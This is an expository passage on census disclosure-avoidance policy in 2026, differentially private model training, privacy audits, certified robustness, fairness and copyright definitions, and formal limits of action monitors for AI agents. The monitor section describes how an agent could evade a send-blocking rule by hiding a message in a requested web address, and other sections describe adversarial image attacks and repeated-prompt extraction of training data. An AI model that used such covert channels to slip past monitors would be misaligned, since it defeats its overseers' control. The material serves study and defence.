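The US Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, ended the use of noise with an administrative order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). The order covers everything published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. It bans noise infusion, defined as modifying a dataset by adding random values, which "shall not be used for any statistical product". It also provides that it should not be read as conflicting with any law, so the duty of confidentiality still applies.

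The ban reaches well beyond differential privacy, which the order does not mention. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) also counts synthetic data and record swapping as noise, which rules out swapping, the method the Bureau used from 1990 to 2010. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026), a summary of an August panel with the Bureau's leaders, reports that the last redistricting data without any noise dated from 1980. Those data had less detail on race, no voting-age figures, and block counts for only some areas.

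The Bureau still allows some randomness, such as probabilistic rounding, which turns 41 into 40 four times out of five and into 45 otherwise. Such rounding cannot satisfy differential privacy, because a true count of 40 always stays 40, so a published 45 proves that the count was not 40.

The department's stated reason is accuracy. The Bureau wrote that noise had raised concerns about whether its statistics were accurate and trustworthy. A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the figures, but did not respond when asked for examples (MTPR, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). At the August panel, officials said that accuracy, detail and confidentiality trade off against one another, and that how to balance them is a policy question rather than a technical one.

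Many in the audience accepted that ministers may put accuracy first but said that banning a method was a technical decision for the agency's experts. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), from an association of people who use public data, argues that the order doesn't even guarantee accuracy, because rounding can introduce larger errors than noise. For instance, rounding a count to the nearest ten gives a typical error of 2.9, compared with 2.8 for Laplace noise with an ε of 0.5.

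Rounding also protects people less reliably than noise of the same size. Suppose a count is 45 with Bob's record and 44 without it. Rounded to the nearest ten, these become 50 and 40, so anyone who knows the other records learns whether Bob is included. A publisher who coarsens enough can avoid this, but loses local detail. John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist when it adopted differential privacy, told NPR that the ban was certain to drastically reduce the detail in redistricting data. Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Bureau, told Talking Points Memo for *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* that people could often undo coarsening and suppression, and that this had motivated much of the early research on differential privacy.

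Critics also suspect political motives. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* reported that two conservative groups, America First Legal and the Center for Renewing America, believed the privacy methods gave Democrats an advantage when seats in Congress were divided among the states. The methods cannot have affected that division, because the Bureau never added noise to the state totals. Officials at the panel denied any political aim. But Jarosz and colleagues reported that leaked plans for 2030 cited the order as a reason to drop questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) also found that the department had removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy in August.

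### Late data and fewer tables

The order first disrupted the American Community Survey, a yearly survey that local governments use to plan roads and schools. In August the Bureau postponed the 2025 results indefinitely. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, blamed the order in a letter to the commerce secretary. The Bureau released the one-year figures on 29 October, six weeks late, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*. These cover only places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a shorter set of tables. The five-year figures, which cover smaller places, normally come out in December. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards a release in January 2027.

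Donna Daily, who had run the survey for years, left the Bureau on 13 November. Some people told Talking Points Memo that she had clashed with political appointees over the order, and others described a more general tension.

| Product | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| American Community Survey, five-year figures | Four years of data with noise and one without in the next release; none with noise from the 2029 edition |
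| 2030 census | New methods needed; a trial version due in mid-2027 |
| County Business Patterns | Bureau is looking for alternatives to noise |
| Main economic indicators | Little change, because most already rely on suppression |
| Job data supplied by states | Noise continues for now, because agreements with 12 states require it |
| Researchers' papers and conference talks | May still use noise, with a disclaimer |

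The order was still in force in December 2026. A new administration could revoke it before the 2030 census, but the Bureau has already had to redesign its research for that census around the ban.

### Training a model on private data

A trained model raises the same privacy problem as a census table, because both are sets of numbers computed from people's data. A language model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text, including names and addresses. In 2016 a Google team including Martín Abadi, who had earlier connected the symbolic and computational views of encryption, published *differentially private gradient descent*, which became the standard method for limiting such leaks.

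Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples and computes a *gradient* for each one, a list of numbers that describes how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error on that example. It then moves the parameters according to the average. A single unusual example can have a very large gradient and pull the model a long way. The private method limits that pull:

1. **Sample.** Choose the batch at random, including each example with a small probability such as 1 per cent.
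2. **Clip.** Compute each example's gradient separately. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. **Add noise.** Add up the clipped gradients, then add normally distributed noise to every number in the sum, with a standard deviation of σ times C.
4. **Update and account.** Divide by the expected batch size, move the parameters, and add the step's privacy loss to the running total. Stop when the total reaches the budget.

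Suppose a model has two parameters, the clipping threshold C is 1, and three examples have gradients (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0). The first has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The other two are shorter than 1 and stay unchanged, so the sum is (0.3, 1.2). Removing any one example changes this sum by a vector of length at most 1, however unusual the example. Clipping therefore limits the sensitivity to 1, and the publisher can choose the noise to suit that limit.

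Sampling strengthens the guarantee, because an adversary does not know whether Bob's example was in a given batch. If a step has an ε of 1 for the examples it uses and includes each with probability 1 per cent, its ε for everybody in the dataset is only about 0.017. Training can take thousands of steps, so the total ε depends heavily on the method used to add them up. In one example from the 2016 paper, 10,000 steps had a total ε of 9.34 under the advanced composition theorem and 1.26 under the more precise method that Abadi and colleagues introduced. The guarantee applies to the trained parameters, so developers can publish them, and post-processing extends it to everything the model writes.

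Training with differential privacy reduces accuracy. On recognizing handwritten digits, an easy task, Abadi and colleagues reached 98.3 per cent without privacy, 97 per cent with an ε of 8, 95 per cent with 2 and 90 per cent with 0.5. The loss is greater for large models because every parameter gets its own noise. With a σ of 1 and a billion parameters, the total length of the noise is about 32,000 times C, while each example contributes at most C. To compensate, developers need enormous batches, which require a lot of computation.

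### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the beginning. Most earlier work had used differential privacy only in the final stage of training, starting from a model trained without it. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Google published the model's scores alongside those of a Gemma 3 model of the same size, trained without differential privacy.

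| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | Score without any knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right ending for a passage (HellaSwag) | 39% | 62% | 25% |
| Easy school science questions (ARC-Easy) | 39% | 73% | about 25% |
| Hard school science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 26% | 38% | about 25% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) | 62% | 63% | 62%, by always answering "yes" |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11% | 40% | near 0% |

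On the hard science questions, VaultGemma scores barely better than chance. It and the model it is compared with score similarly on yes-or-no questions, but neither does much better than always answering "yes", so those scores are weak evidence of how much privacy reduces performance. Google compared VaultGemma's usefulness with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Google prompted the model with 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from training documents and found no detectable tendency for it to produce the next 50. The formal guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person. The model's behaviour can hardly depend on a fact about Bob that appears in only one sequence, but Google acknowledges that the model may learn a fact that appears in thousands. Someone whose writing fills ten sequences has a group guarantee with an ε of 20, which is weaker than the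 guarantee the 2020 census gave each respondent.

### Measuring ε by attack

The proof behind private training applies only if the code correctly implements the algorithm. An error in the clipping or the noise can go unnoticed, because a model trained with too little noise still works well, often better than it would with the right amount. *Privacy auditing* looks for such errors by running an attack and calculating the smallest ε consistent with its success.

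Under Wasserman and Zhou's limit, an attack's detection rate is at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with an unusual example, known as a *canary*, and 1,000 without it. The attack reports the canary in 300 of the models that had it and in 20 of those that didn't. The detection rate is 15 times the false-alarm rate so, ignoring δ, ε appears to be at least ln 15, or about 2.7. Allowing for chance in both counts, the auditor can claim with 95 per cent confidence that ε is at least 2.2. If the developer had promised an ε of 1, the proof or the code contains an error.

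In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited a new version of private training whose designers had reported an ε of 0.21 together with unusually high accuracy. They trained many thousands of small models and showed that the true ε was at least 2.79. The discrepancy arose because the published code added too little noise.

An audit can refute a claimed ε but cannot confirm one, because a better attack might show that the true value is higher. The size of the experiment also limits the result. Even if an attack on the 2,000 models were right every time, the auditor could claim only that ε was at least 5.6. In 2021 Milad Nasr and colleagues found a large gap between the measured and proved values of ε when the attacker saw only the final model and the data were ordinary. The gap nearly closed when they let the attacker see every training step and choose the gradients, as the proof allows. The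 gap for the weaker attacker may mean that real models are more private than the proof guarantees, or that nobody has found the best attack.

Training thousands of models the size of VaultGemma is impractical. In 2023 Thomas Steinke, Nasr and Matthew Jagielski published an auditing method that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries, tosses a coin to decide whether to include each one, trains the model, and guesses which were included. With an ε of 1, each guess is right with probability at most 73 per cent, so a much higher share of correct guesses indicates a fault.

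### Who sets the number

The Census Bureau kept secret the rate at which it swapped households in the 2010 census, so outsiders could only guess how much protection swapping gave. For the 2020 census it published both its method and ε. Demographers, a state government and computer scientists could then argue about whether ε should be 4, 10.3 or 17.14, and test how each value changed the counts they cared about.

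Comparing values of ε also requires knowing the unit each one protects. Apple's total applied to a day of reports, VaultGemma's to a sequence and the Bureau's to a person, so the smallest ε does not necessarily give the best protection. The definition also does not specify who should choose ε. Apple chose it for its users, Google chose it for the people whose writing trained VaultGemma, and a committee of officials chose it for the census. Commerce Department officials then overruled the Bureau's use of the method altogether, without the public comment or expert review that such changes usually receive.

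Officials at the August panel were right that deciding how much risk to accept has always been a matter of policy. But the order doesn't set a figure for that risk, and the Bureau says it will assess coarsened tables case by case. When the Bureau publishes its trial version for 2030, people who think the protection is too weak or the tables are too vague will therefore have no ε to dispute.

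## The same method applied to robustness, fairness and copyright, 2012–2025

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change an output. The record can be a person's data, but it can also be a pixel in a photograph or a poem in a training set. Researchers have used the definition, or the reasoning behind it, to define properties other than secrecy, with mixed results.

### Certifying an image classifier

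An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that gives a picture a label such as "stop sign". An attacker can often make it choose the wrong label by changing the picture so slightly that people don't notice. Designers proposed many defences, but most failed once attackers adapted to them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded all ten methods they studied for detecting altered pictures.

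One way out of this cycle was to define robustness. A picture can be represented as a list x of pixel values. The classifier f is *robust* at x against changes of size L if f(x + α) = f(x) for every change α whose length is at most L. Length can be measured in several ways, but here it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The pictures within distance L of x form a *norm ball*.

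*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as a database and each pixel as a record. Its classifier adds random noise to the pixels, or to an early stage of the network's calculation, and picks the label with the highest average score over many noisy runs. If the noise provides differential privacy for changes of length 1, such a change can raise or lower any label's average score by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small term for δ. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so this bound covers everything the network does after the noise is added. The leading label keeps the highest score after the change if its original score is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, plus (1 + e^ε)δ. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a label that scores 0.70 keeps its lead if no other label scores above 0.24.

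Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact limit for normally distributed noise. Their *smoothed* classifier outputs the label that f gives most often to copies of x with noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel. If f gives the top label with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, no change shorter than

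R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the curve below it. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64.

Like a reduction, the proof does not depend on how f works. Among all classifiers that give the top label to noisy copies of x with probability p₁, the worst case is the one that gives that label least often after the attacker changes x. A classic result about statistical tests shows that this worst classifier divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If this classifier still gives the top label most often, so does f. Guaranteeing a larger R would require knowing more about f, because the worst classifier's most common answer changes just beyond R.

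Nobody can compute p₁ and p₂ exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling and has a small, adjustable chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Length of change | Pictures labelled correctly, with a certificate | Pictures labelled correctly when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
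| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A length of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the classifier less accurate.

### Attacks outside the ball

The theorem holds only inside the ball, and attackers do not have to stay there. Spammers trying to get explicit pictures past a filter can cover part of the picture with a large coloured rectangle. A sticker on a stop sign changes few pixels but changes them a lot. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of smoothing to regions of other shapes, but someone still has to choose the shape. Each certificate also covers only one picture, and Lecuyer and colleagues noted that researchers had not agreed on which pictures a classifier should be expected to handle.

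*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) removed the limit on how far an adversary may alter an example. The adversary can choose any test examples, and the classifier can decline to answer. Suppose a program has to learn which temperatures a vaccine tolerates, and knows only that they form a single range. In its training examples, doses survived at 3, 5 and 7 degrees and spoiled at 1 and 10. It can answer "fine" from 3 to 7 and "spoiled" at 1 or below and at 10 or above, and decline to answer at other temperatures. It will then never be wrong, whatever temperatures the adversary picks. With more training examples these gaps shrink, so the program rarely has to decline ordinary questions.

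If every dose in training spoiled, the good range could lie in any gap between the examples, and an adversary could put all its questions there. Being able to decline is then not enough. The program also has to receive the whole batch of questions before answering any, so the designer moves last, unlike in Shannon's game, where the codebreaker did. The program declines every gap that contains more than, say, five questions and answers "spoiled" everywhere else. Since the good range fits inside one gap, the program makes at most five mistakes.

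Their definition requires that, with high probability, the share of ordinary examples the classifier declines plus the share of the adversary's examples it gets wrong is at most ε. Because refusals count only on ordinary examples, a classifier can't meet the definition by declining everything, but it can decline every strange example. Learning is slower under this definition. If d measures how varied the possible rules are and n is the number of examples, the error shrinks like √(d/n) instead of d/n. For a d of 100 and a million examples, that is 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent, ignoring constants and logarithms.

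The theorem assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known family and does not change after training. The experiments were small and used handwritten letters. Goldwasser and colleagues also warned against using the method where it could refuse some groups of people more often than others, as when a face classifier has been trained mainly on light-skinned faces.

### Who decides which people are alike

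Unequal treatment had been the subject of an earlier definition. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, required that similar people receive similar treatment. A randomized classifier M satisfies *individual fairness* if, for every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d is the distance between the people for the task at hand and D is the distance between their probabilities of each outcome. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60 per cent chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 50 and 70 per cent.

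Differential privacy is the special case of individual fairness in which datasets take the place of people, the distance between two datasets is ε times the number of records in which they differ, and D is measured by the logarithm of the probability ratio. Like differential privacy, individual fairness survives post-processing, but it can fail under composition, as in the baby-clothes advertisement.

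Dwork and colleagues argued that selecting equal shares of each group did not guarantee fairness. An employer could interview the same share of every group but deliberately pick the least qualified members of one group. Their definition prevents this, provided that someone supplies d, the measure of how similar two people are for the task. They expected a regulator or a civil-rights organization to supply it and wanted it to be public. They called justifying the assumption that such a measure is available one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

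*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) showed that a small random sample of distances is enough if the promise covers similar groups of people rather than every similar pair. Someone still has to judge the sample, and in practice analysts may use a standard formula. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tested four models that predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and all four failed. The test matched each prisoner from a protected racial group with the closest prisoner outside it. It measured closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much attributes vary and how they are correlated, but not for whether an attribute ought to count. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, two people who behaved identically may have different records and therefore be measured as far apart.

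### Three criteria that conflict

Fairness criteria that compare groups need no such measure, but they conflict with each other. In 2016 the journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues reported that COMPAS, a tool for estimating defendants' risk of rearrest, was more likely to overstate that risk for black defendants and understate it for white ones. Others replied that a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

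Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, stated the two sides' criteria precisely:

- *Calibration*: within each group, 30 per cent of the people who score 0.3 go on to be rearrested, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who will not be rearrested have the same average score in both groups.
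- *Balance for the positive class*: people who will be rearrested also have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that no scoring method can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal rearrest rates or the method predicts perfectly. Let b be a group's rearrest rate, u the average score of its members who are not rearrested, and v the average score of those who are. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to b, so (1 − b)u + bv = b, or (1 − b)u = b(1 − v). The other two conditions require u and v to be the same in both groups, so b must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, with u = 0 and v = 1.

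Suppose the rearrest rates are 50 and 20 per cent, and v is 0.6 in both groups. Then u has to be 0.4 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, so people in the first group who are not rearrested get risk scores four times as high on average. Approximate versions of the criteria also conflict, and the theorem applies to both judges and software. Alexandra Chouldechova published a similar result the same year.

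These criteria describe different ideas, whereas the three definitions of secrecy from the 1980s were equivalent. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one criterion over the others.

### Predictions that pass a class of tests

Even judging whether a prediction is accurate is difficult. If a tool gives a defendant a 20 per cent chance of rearrest, he will either be rearrested or not, and neither result shows that the number was wrong. Dwork and several co-authors applied the security game to this problem in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). A test receives a randomly chosen person and an outcome, which is either the actual one or one drawn at random with the predicted probability. The predictor passes if, for every test in a chosen class, the probability that the test returns "yes" differs by at most ε between the two cases.

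Suppose a third of defendants are young, and 40 per cent of them are rearrested, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. A predictor that gives everybody a 20 per cent chance of rearrest passes a test that looks only at outcomes, because the overall rate is 20 per cent. It fails a test that checks whether a person is both young and rearrested, because this is true of 13 per cent of real defendants but would be true of only 7 per cent if rearrests occurred at the predicted rate. If a predictor passed every efficient test, no amount of observation could refute it.

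*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) applied the idea to decisions based on predictions. If outcomes were drawn from the predicted probabilities, choosing the action with the lowest expected loss would be optimal by definition. If suitable tests cannot distinguish outcomes drawn this way from real ones, the same choices do nearly as well in reality as any rule in a given family.

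This defines accurate prediction but does not settle the argument over COMPAS. The tests can check calibration in each group, so a predictor that passes them must usually fail one of the balance criteria, as would a predictor that used the true probabilities.

### Models that might have copied

To win a copyright case in the United States, the owner of a work must show that the defendant had access to it and produced something substantially similar. A company that trains a model on copyrighted text has had access to all of it. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) therefore compares the model with a "safe" one trained without the work. A model is *k-near access-free* if, for every copyrighted work and every prompt, it is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output. For example, if k is 10 and the safe model would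 reproduce a poem by chance with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the real model would do so with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁰.

Unlike differential privacy, this limits only the outputs and needs no added noise, so a model could store a whole novel in its parameters as long as it never printed the text. Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. Their combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, scaled so that they add up to 1. If each model recites a different memorized poem half the time, the other model gives that poem a probability of practically zero, so the combined model almost never recites either.

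In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), Aloni Cohen, who had earlier re-identified the EdX students, proved that such models can still give users verbatim copies. One problem is composition, where a user combines many answers. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss, and the real model answers prompt number j with a coin slightly biased towards the j-th bit of the training data. With k = 0.1, the real model gives the correct bit 53.6% of the time. A user who repeats each prompt 10,000 times and takes the majority answer recovers the data almost perfectly, however long it is.

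Sometimes one prompt is enough to make the combined model reproduce a copyrighted work. A training method could store each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect, and recite the work when given that description. Only one half of the data contains the work, so only one of the two models recites it. The other gives many outputs a small probability, including that work. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and rescales the results to sum to one. Since the first model gives every other output a probability of zero, the combined model recites the stored work every time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because k can depend on the prompt in this construction and is very large for this prompt.

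Li, Shen and Kawaguchi tested an image model protected by a variant of the method. By repeatedly prompting it with a picture's original caption, they raised the rate of copying from 0.4 to 13.6 per cent. Their variant differed from the published algorithm, so the result is only partial evidence of how well that algorithm works.

### A clean room for blameless users

Cohen based his replacement on the clean room, in which engineers copy what a product does from a description without seeing the product. In his version, the developer imagines retraining the model without a given work or anything derived from it. A user is *β-blameless* if, using that retrained model, she would produce something substantially similar to the missing work with probability at most β. A training method is *(κ, β)-clean* if every β-blameless user copies with probability at most κ when she uses the real model, however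 many prompts she tries.

Differentially private training achieves this if no more than one item in the data derives from any copyrighted work. Whatever the user does with the trained model is post-processing, so extra prompts cost nothing. Moving from the clean room to the real model multiplies the risk for each work by at most e^ε and adds δ. Summing over N copyrighted works gives

κ = (e^ε · N + 1)β + Nδ.

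With 10,000 works, an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, a user who accepts a 10 per cent risk needs a β of about four in a million. Cohen guesses that a careful person could manage one in a million or even one in a billion. With 200,000 works and an ε of 5, she would need about three in a billion, and a novelist who wanted a risk of one in a billion would need three in 10¹⁷. (The paper prints larger values of β for this second case, but they do not follow from its formula.)

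Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits he has no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, beyond his conviction that he could. Finding all the derived works also takes legal judgement. He thinks this is feasible for tens of thousands of items, which is enough to adapt an existing model, but hopeless for the data needed to train a large model from scratch.

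Lawyers have objected to the whole approach. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann pointed out that it is no defence to say you would have copied the work from somewhere else. Cohen accepts this and claims only to limit the chance of copying. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argued that such guarantees restrict lawful uses, such as borrowing ideas, and fail to cover passages that recur in many works. Cohen's rule about derived works addresses only the problem of recurring passages.

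### Judgements the definitions leave open

Near access-freeness failed, even though its theorem is correct, because it limits each answer separately, just as k-anonymity considered each table separately. Cohen's theorem covers the whole conversation. It also covers every possible event, so it holds however a court interprets "substantially similar". Semantic security has the same advantage because it covers every function of the message.

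The norm ball and individual fairness lack this advantage, because both need someone to say in advance which pictures or people count as alike. The usual rule for pictures is easy to compute but leaves out many real attacks. No formula can settle which people are alike, and a regulator who published a rule for loans would not end the dispute, because any lender's scores would still fail at least one of the three group criteria unless the two groups repaid at the same rate or lenders could predict repayment perfectly.

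## Why a guarantee against leakage is not a guarantee of good behaviour

A semantically secure cipher protects a message without anyone having to decide which facts about it are sensitive. Zero-knowledge and differential privacy share this advantage, because all three definitions compare the real situation with one where the secret is absent.

| Definition | Real situation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
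| Semantic security | The adversary sees a ciphertext | The adversary sees no ciphertext |
| Zero-knowledge | The verifier talks to a prover who knows the secret | The verifier runs a simulator that does not know it |
| Differential privacy | The publisher uses Bob's record | The publisher runs the same procedure without it |

If the two situations give nearly the same results, the adversary has gained almost nothing, whatever the secret was.

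A useless system can satisfy all three definitions. An encryption scheme that turns every message into the same blank is semantically secure, a prover that sends nothing is zero-knowledge, and an office that publishes an empty table has an ε of zero. Each definition therefore needs a separate requirement that makes the system useful. For encryption, the requirement is only that decrypting an encryption of m returns m. For zero-knowledge proofs it is completeness, and for a published count it is a limit on the error.

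A model that never answers leaks nothing, but it is not aligned, because its developers and users intend it to be useful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines security games for AI systems that leave the definition of acceptable behaviour to be filled in. It is represented by a predicate φ, a rule that accepts or rejects each combination of a prompt, its context (such as retrieved documents) and the system's answer. In the completeness game, there is no attacker, and the answer must satisfy φ with probability at least p. In the security game, an attacker with stated powers tries to get an answer that violates φ, and its advantage is how far it raises the failure rate above 1 − p. If p is 0.9, which allows failure on 10 per cent of ordinary prompts, and an attacker can make the system fail on 30 per cent, the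 advantage is 20 percentage points.

The games are precise, but φ is not, because it has to capture what is correct, useful and harmless. Villa and colleagues state that nobody can implement it. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant about the next meeting, and the assistant gives the correct but useless reply that it is the one after the current meeting.

They also argue that a classifier cannot hide every training example and still tell a cat from a dog. That is true if the adversary's advantage must be negligible, for the same reason that a useful ε must be at least about 1/n. But with a moderate ε, a model can learn what many examples have in common.

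### Bad things, good things and comparisons between runs

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement on a program. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something eventually will. "Safety" is a technical term here, and the event ruled out need not be harmful.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of safety and liveness properties. A run of a program is an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever, and a property is a set of allowed runs. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. For a liveness property, any finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property.

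Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using other software, is arranging a trip. "Never spend more than €500" is a safety property, because once the agent has overspent, the violation is permanent. "Eventually book a flight" is a liveness property, because the agent can still book one no matter how long it has delayed.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given any property P, let S contain the runs that, at every point, could still continue in a way that satisfies P. Let L contain the runs in P and all the runs outside S. Then S is a safety property, L is a liveness property, and the runs in both are exactly those in P.

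An agent that does nothing will never overspend, but it will also never book a flight. A demand for action can be either a liveness property or a safety property, depending on whether it has a deadline. A demand that the agent eventually book a flight is a liveness property, which even a flight booked after the conference would satisfy. Adding "by Friday" makes it a safety property, because nobody can undo reaching Friday without a ticket.

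Secrecy belongs to neither class. If an assistant with access to a confidential file answers "yes" to a question, nobody can tell from that run whether it leaked anything, because that depends on what it would have answered if the file had been different. Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a condition on the whole set of runs that a system can produce.

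In one example, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If a programmer removes the first two options, the system always prints the secret. Removing runs can never break a safety property, but here doing so destroys secrecy. The rule also ignores probabilities. If the original system chose each option a third of the time, an output of 1 would be twice as likely when the secret was 1 as when it was 0, which in differential privacy is an ε of 0.69.

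Some hyperproperties can be checked like safety properties. To test whether a program's public output depends on a secret, a programmer can run two copies side by side with different secrets and treat any difference in their public outputs as the bad thing. Clarkson and Schneider proved that this works for any rule whose violation always shows up in a fixed number of runs. It does not work for averages, because no set of slow responses proves that a system's mean response time is over a second. Enough fast responses in other runs could bring the mean down. A promise that an assistant answers 99 per cent of questions correctly is also a claim about an average.

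### What a monitor can enforce

Engineers increasingly try to control AI agents by checking each action before it takes effect. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what such a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program before it breaks a rule. The monitor sees only one run, does not know what the program will do next, and must decide after finitely many steps. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. For example, once a seller has taken payment, the monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop acting.

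There are even safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. It cannot guarantee that no user waits more than ten seconds, or that an agent books a flight by Friday, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, extended the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

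Secrecy is not a safety property, so monitors enforce a stricter rule instead, such as forbidding a program to send messages after it has read a file. This also blocks harmless messages, and the strictest such rule forbids everything. A rule like the first works only if its author has identified every way of sending a message, and Schneider warned that some might be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For example, an agent that can browse the web could send a message by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

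Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved that monitors can also enforce some liveness properties if they can suppress or insert actions. Such a monitor could hold back a payment until the service arrives. They also required monitors to be *transparent*, which means that a monitor must preserve the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. This is the usefulness requirement for monitors, and it excludes a monitor that blocks everything. They could state this requirement exactly because the rule was already exact.

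### Guarantees that do more than hide

Cryptographers can give guarantees against every adversary for properties other than secrecy. Unforgeability assures a recipient that the signer signed a message, and soundness assures a verifier that a claim is true. The ideal functionalities of universal composability specify the result of a computation, such as who won an auction, as well as what stays secret.

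These guarantees are still prohibitions, and a scheme can satisfy them without being useful. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound, and a signature scheme whose checker rejects everything is unforgeable. If the adversary can block messages, even a protocol that never finishes can match an ideal functionality, so cryptographers separately require that honest parties get their results when the messages arrive. Such extra requirements demand action, and cryptographers can also state them and prove that a scheme meets them. Proving either kind of requirement takes an exact definition of failure, given by comparison with a baseline or by a specification.

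| Requirement | Type | What decides whether a system has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic security | Prohibition | Baseline: an adversary without the ciphertext |
| Unforgeability | Prohibition | Specification: the list of messages the signer signed |
| "Never offend anyone" | Prohibition | No exact rule |
| Correct decryption | Demand | Specification: the original message |
| "Book a flight by Friday" | Demand | Specification: the booking and the date |
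| "Give helpful answers" | Demand | No exact rule |

A specification does not have to be easy to check. The verifier in the square protocol cannot tell on its own whether y is a square modulo N, but cryptographers can still prove that the protocol is sound because "square" has an exact definition.

Even an exact rule may fail to capture what its author meant. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definitions were correct, because good and bad things "are not well-defined concepts". They defended the definitions partly by pointing to how simple they were in topology, a branch of mathematics. Parts of alignment, such as a limit on an agent's spending, can be specified exactly. For the rest, people can often recognize a bad answer but cannot write a rule that covers all the answers they have not seen.

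### The harm a model adds

A developer could try to measure harm against a baseline by asking how much more damage someone could do with a model than without it. A direct copy of semantic security would make the model useless, because it would require that users learn nothing from the model that they could not have worked out alone. An assistant, like a published table, has no key that would let only good readers learn from it. Differential privacy does not help, because it protects facts about individuals, and a recipe for a poison is general knowledge, like the link between smoking and lung disease.

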